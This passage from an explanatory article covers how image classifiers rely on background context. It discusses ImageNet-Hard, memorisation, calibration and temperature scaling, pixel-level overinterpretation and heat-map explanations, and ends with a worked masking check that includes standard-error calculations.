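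The same caution applies to the paper's most striking figure, that ViT-B/32 could classify 45.2% of ImageNet photographs from the background alone under the best zoom. This is higher than the figure in the table because it is based on revised labels that accept several objects per photograph. A zoom onto a second labelled object in the background could therefore count as correct. The network also had up to 168 attempts per photograph, and that many random guesses among 1,000 labels would include a given label about 15% of the time. With one standard crop and the same revised labels, accuracy was 13.4%.

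These figures are also weak evidence about depth. The four convolutional networks range from 8 layers to 50, but in all of them accuracy on the background alone was between 8% and 9% of accuracy on the object alone. The figure was 14% for ViT-B/32 and 13% for CLIP, so the transformers may get more information from backgrounds. But masks are unnatural and may disrupt some designs more than others.

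ViT-B/32 could classify most photographs without their backgrounds. With the revised labels and the best zoom, it correctly classified 98.8% of the full photographs and 95.5% of the versions showing only the object. By this measure, about 3% of photographs required context. The share is probably higher for a network that gets one attempt, since it can't search for the crop that shows the object most clearly.

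Zooming in on the centre improved the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier networks misclassified, but it made CLIP less accurate on both. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already focus on the right region, or may need some of the background that zooming removes, but they don't test which explanation is correct.

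Some photographs, 0.39% of the validation set, were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network at every zoom level, whether zooming removed context or added it. They included dark or blurred pictures, rare forms of an object, misleading shadows, and scenes with many objects.

### Whether larger networks do better on rare images

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from 10,980 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified at all 324 zooms. In 2023, they tested other models on it with a single crop. AlexNet scored 7.3%, ResNet-18 10.9%, VGG-16 12.0% and ResNet-50 14.7%. The best model, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. It is larger than the others, but it also takes input images 800 pixels wide and was trained on additional photographs.

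CLIP-type models trained on the same LAION-2B captions allow a closer comparison. Their accuracy on ImageNet-Hard rose with size, from 6.1% for ViT-B/32 to 10.1% for ViT-L/14, 13.0% for ViT-H/14 and 15.9% for ViT-bigG/14. Agarwal and colleagues found that the three largest of these models made about the same number of background errors, so the gain may come from recognising unusual objects better rather than from relying less on context. The labels add some uncertainty, since the researchers estimate that 14.7% are wrong or debatable.

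Larger networks might do better on rare images because they can memorise more. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) measured memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without a particular example:

memorisation = P(correct on the example, if it was in training) − P(correct on the example, if it was left out)

If networks recognise a photograph of an odd-looking harmonica 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.75. Comparing the same networks' accuracy on a test photograph measures how much training on the harmonica photograph helped them recognise the test photograph. The paper found that memorised examples significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. It argues that this matters most for rare types, because a network may have only one or two examples to learn from.

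Sagawa and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their large models memorised the rare training examples, such as waterbirds on land, and still failed on new ones. Both results can be true, because memorising a photograph of a harmonica in a shop window may help a network classify a similar photograph without teaching it to recognise harmonicas in general when no one is playing them.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* doesn't compare networks of different widths, but it suggests that compressing a network would probably affect how much it can memorise. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) studied pruning, a form of compression that removes a share of a trained network's weights. It compared the most common answer among many pruned networks with the most common answer among unpruned ones. The images where the two differed tended to be atypical. The method needs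 no labels, so it also picks out images that the unpruned networks got wrong.

Pruning is only a rough substitute for making a network narrower, because it can remove weights without removing whole channels. The study also didn't examine context. A pruned network could be worse at classifying an atypical harmonica because it has lost a detector for an unusual shape, or because it has lost one for hands.

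Nguyen and colleagues varied width and depth directly, and their results suggest that extra size improves accuracy most on moderately hard images. On CIFAR-10, larger networks improved most on images that smaller networks usually, but not always, classified correctly. They did worse than smaller networks on some other images.

Once a network is very large for its training set, extra layers may also add little to its recognition of either objects or their context. In such networks, long runs of consecutive layers produced almost the same output, and removing blocks from these runs hardly affected accuracy. Narrower networks showed the same pattern when trained on less data.

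## Checking whether a classifier can be trusted on a difficult image

A user can't tell from a classifier's confidence whether the evidence for its answer came from the object or from the context, so high confidence doesn't mean that the object is clearly visible. For example, a network can be 90% confident in "harmonica" because of the player's face and hands, even when the hands hide most of the instrument. That confidence may be justified, since most photographs with a face and hands in that position may well contain a harmonica.

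A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence, then compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are correct, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

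A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors that depend on context. A network might label 1,000 photographs "harmonica", each with 90% confidence. In 900 of them, someone is holding something to their mouth, and 846 of those labels are correct. The other 100 show no person, and only 54 of those labels are correct. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so the ECE is zero, but the network is overconfident by 36 percentage points when there is no person.

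### Calibration, depth and width

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the depth of networks with 64 filters per layer and the width of networks with 14 layers. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width because the larger networks were more overconfident.

They think this happens because training continues to reward confidence after a network has fitted its training examples. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer was already right. A larger network can raise p in this way on more of its training examples, and the extra confidence carries over to new photographs, where it is less often justified.

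Besides size, a weaker penalty on large weights made calibration worse. So did batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training.

| Photographs | Network | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0 | 2.3 |
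| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Temperature scaling corrects much of the overconfidence by dividing all of a network's raw label scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. If "harmonica" scores 4, "flute" scores 2 and the other labels are negligible, the confidence in "harmonica" is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2. Researchers choose T using photographs that the network wasn't trained on. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so a network that mistakes corn on the cob for a harmonica will still do so, but with a different confidence.

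In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would predict. But on photographs heavily corrupted by blur, noise or other distortions, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated.

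Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) are a poor reason to choose one network over another. In a family of ResNet-based models, Minderer and colleagues could make the more accurate models look either better or worse calibrated by changing the number of bins used to compute ECE. They also compared two of these models when each could decline to answer if its confidence was low. The larger model's ECE was 0.9 points worse, but its error rate was 8 points lower, and it was the better choice even when the models declined up to 70% of the images.

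### Newer models and unfamiliar images

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older vision transformer that was right 81.8% of the time.

This underconfidence helped on harder images. Unfamiliar photographs usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model but narrows it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-A, calibration got much worse in the older models and stayed about the same in the newer ones. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence, so it could make calibration worse on harder images. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, it raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points.

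The advantage may come from training rather than architecture. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the models on medical images and tested them on corrupted skin photographs, calibration got worse as errors increased, even in the newer designs.

An image can be difficult even when it has no visible corruption. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, then tested them on clear photographs of subtypes missing from the training set.

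| Network | Accuracy, familiar → new types (%) | Confidence, familiar → new types (%) | ECE, familiar → new types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7 → 51.3 | 82.8 → 72.7 | 2.1 → 21.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 81.2 | 2.6 → 21.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 → 50.1 | 92.5 → 83.9 | 8.4 → 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 → 61.3 | 95.4 → 86.7 | 4.1 → 25.4 |

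On new types, accuracy fell by about 30 points in every network, but confidence fell by only about 10. The drops were almost the same in the deeper ResNet as in the shallower one. The researchers also corrupted familiar photographs until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new types. Averaged over four collections, corruption lowered its confidence by 17.3 points, while new types lowered it by only 9.9.

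A harmonica in a shop window might cause the same problem, because the photograph doesn't look damaged. But Su and colleagues varied the object rather than its surroundings, so their results don't show how confidence changes without familiar context. Recalibrating on familiar types reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Researchers have also tried to make confidence more reliable using only ordinary photographs. *TrustMix* (2026) introduced a recalibration method that had the lowest or joint-lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on heavily corrupted images, with networks including VGG-16 and ResNet-152. This corruption leaves the player in the picture, so the test doesn't cover missing context either.

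A user may care less about the exact percentage than about whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 77 sets of corrupted or unusual ImageNet pictures, the average was 0.85 for both a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, and 0.83 for an EfficientNet.

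They then added a detector that compares a photograph's features with those of training photographs that have the predicted label. It raised the three averages by less than 0.01, with larger gains on natural photographs such as those in ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim note that it can't catch an error if the photograph's features are typical of the wrong label. For example, it could miss a person eating corn misclassified as "harmonica" if the network's features for "harmonica" mostly describe a face and raised hands.

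### Confident answers from a few pixels

A classifier can be highly confident about a picture that people can't recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident in its answer. They define overinterpretation as a network finding strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people.

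For the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, they used a procedure called backward selection:

1. Replace each remaining pixel in turn with the average colour and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers that confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, then restore pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

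This would be too slow for ImageNet photographs, so there they used gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

To test whether such pixels are useful in general, the researchers kept the top 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and masked the rest. They tested the original networks on these pictures and trained new networks on them.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
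| Original network, full pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Original network, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Original network, random 5% of pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| New network, trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New network, trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy with 95% of the picture missing, and on average they were slightly more confident than before. Four people then tried to classify 100 of these pictures, all of which the networks had originally classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The people were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown full CIFAR-10 pictures.

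On ImageNet, an Inception-v3 classifier needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the edges of the photograph, where context is more common than the object. They were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table for a pizza, and included bamboo for a panda.

These results show which pixels are enough for a confident answer, but the network may rely on others when it has the whole photograph. For example, an Inception-v3 that can recognise a pizza from the plate may also be able to recognise it from the cheese. The selection also preserves the first network's answer, so the pattern of surviving pixels may partly encode that answer, and a new network could learn to infer the answer from that pattern. This might explain some of the retrained networks' high accuracy.

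Carter and colleagues also found that networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on photographs they misclassified than on ones they classified correctly. A classification may therefore deserve more suspicion if the network can make it confidently from very few pixels. They didn't rank the architectures by how many pixels each needed, because the networks' confidence levels weren't comparable.

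### Heat maps as a warning

A user could instead check a heat map for signs that the network relied on the wrong thing. This has worked at least once, when earlier researchers used a heat-map method to show that an Inception-v3 relied on snow to identify wolves. But people already suspect that a network may rely on snow in photographs of wolves, and with other images a user may not know what cue to look for.

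Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They trained some networks to depend on a cue and confirmed that others did not, so they knew what a correct heat map should show.

When the photograph contained the tag, heat maps from the networks that depended on it usually marked it. Maps from normal networks often marked the tag too, which led to false alarms. The maps were much less reliable for the blurred background. When the photograph didn't contain the tag, they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network. Similarly, a heat map for a photograph of a harmonica without a player might not reveal that the network usually relies on players.

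Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible cues | Warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
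| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training photographs | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps made people a little more cautious, but the typical user was undecided about the faulty classifier. The only group that clearly rejected it had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. For harmonicas, the user would have to think of "hands" or "face" before running the test.

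*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. A high score would be useful in practice only if people could also notice the difference.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers to new pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that every method helped with a classifier trained on a biased set of huskies and wolves, and that Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped most. None significantly helped people understand failures on ImageNet. One obvious bias is easier to learn from examples than the many reasons a network fails on hard photographs.

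Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that heat maps sometimes helped people, but often had no effect or made their performance worse. When people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answers, heat maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, whereas when people classified images themselves with the AI's help, heat maps usually helped only if it was right. So a user trying to decide whether a blurry object is a harmonica may get the least help when the network is wrong. The choice of heat-map method mattered surprisingly little.

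Another approach is to trace an error back to the training photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that marks the regions of those photographs that contributed to it. The researchers tested the method with a planted patch that could make a network mistake ships for dogs. They knew where the patch was, so the test doesn't show whether a user would recognise an unfamiliar cue.

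### Agreement between architectures

If VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 all label an image "harmonica", their agreement is stronger evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each network misclassifies 25% of a set of hard photographs. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only about 1.6% of them (0.25³). But if one misleading cue causes all three to misclassify the same 15% of the photographs, adding more networks with the same weakness won't bring the shared error rate below 15%.

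Networks trained on ImageNet share many errors, and they all learned from the same harmonica photographs, many of which include a player. The pixel experiments suggest that networks can share a source of evidence without using identical pixels. One ResNet-18 reached 94.8% accuracy on 5% of the pixels, but on those same pixels a second ResNet-18 reached only 25.8% and a VGG-16 27.5%. Yet when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pixels selected with a different architecture, the networks performed well in all six combinations tested.

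Combining networks still helps somewhat. Averaging the outputs of five ResNet-18s raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%, and the combined network needed more pixels to give a confident answer, so a few stray pixels are less likely to determine the result. Combining networks offers less protection against a cue as large as a face, because one network could use the eyes and another the chin. Agreement is more reassuring if the networks still agree after someone masks the player.

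### A masking check

The following check estimates how much two networks rely on the people in an image. The numbers are invented. A researcher collects 200 hard photographs of objects with people nearby and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has a grey mask over the people but not the object. The other, the control, has a grey mask of equal area over another part of the surroundings. Both networks classify all three versions without retraining.

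| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original photographs | 150 | 150 |
| Correct with people masked | 120 | 128 |
| Correct with an equal area masked elsewhere | 141 | 142 |
| Loss with people masked (points) | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Loss with the control mask (points) | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Loss due to people (points) | 10.5 | 7.0 |

The control is necessary because any large grey patch can disturb a network. Without it, the researcher would attribute all 15 points of A's loss to hiding the people, even though masking something else also causes a loss of 4.5 points. The control mask should be similar in shape to the mask over the people and about as close to the object. It may still cover useful context, such as a microphone stand, in which case the subtraction would underestimate the effect of people.

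Network A seems to depend on people more than B does, but the difference is only seven photographs. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher counts the photographs on which the two masks lead to different results. Let b be the number that a network gets right only with the control mask, and c the number it gets right only with people masked. The loss due to people is d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

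SE = √(((b + c)/n − d²)/n)

Suppose b is 31 and c is 10 for network A, and b is 25 and c is 11 for network B. The standard errors are 3.1 and 3.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 17 points for A and from about 1 to 13 for B, so both networks probably depend to some extent on people in the images.

The two estimates differ by 3.5 points. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 12. The data would then be compatible with A depending more on people, B depending more, or no difference.

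Both networks classify the same photographs, so their results will probably be correlated, which reduces the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval still runs from about −2.5 to 9.5. The interval would exclude zero only if masking affected the two networks differently on no more than about a dozen of the 200 photographs. That is unlikely because even a single network changes many of its answers during training.

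If the estimates are independent, the researcher would need about 2,400 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.5 points. A claim about the classifiers' architectures would also require several trained copies of each.

The same masks can help with a single difficult photograph. If the classifier's answer changes from "harmonica" to "flute" when the player is masked, but stays "harmonica" under control masks in several positions, the original answer probably depended on the player. It could still be correct, so someone should look at the instrument itself or take a clearer photograph of it.
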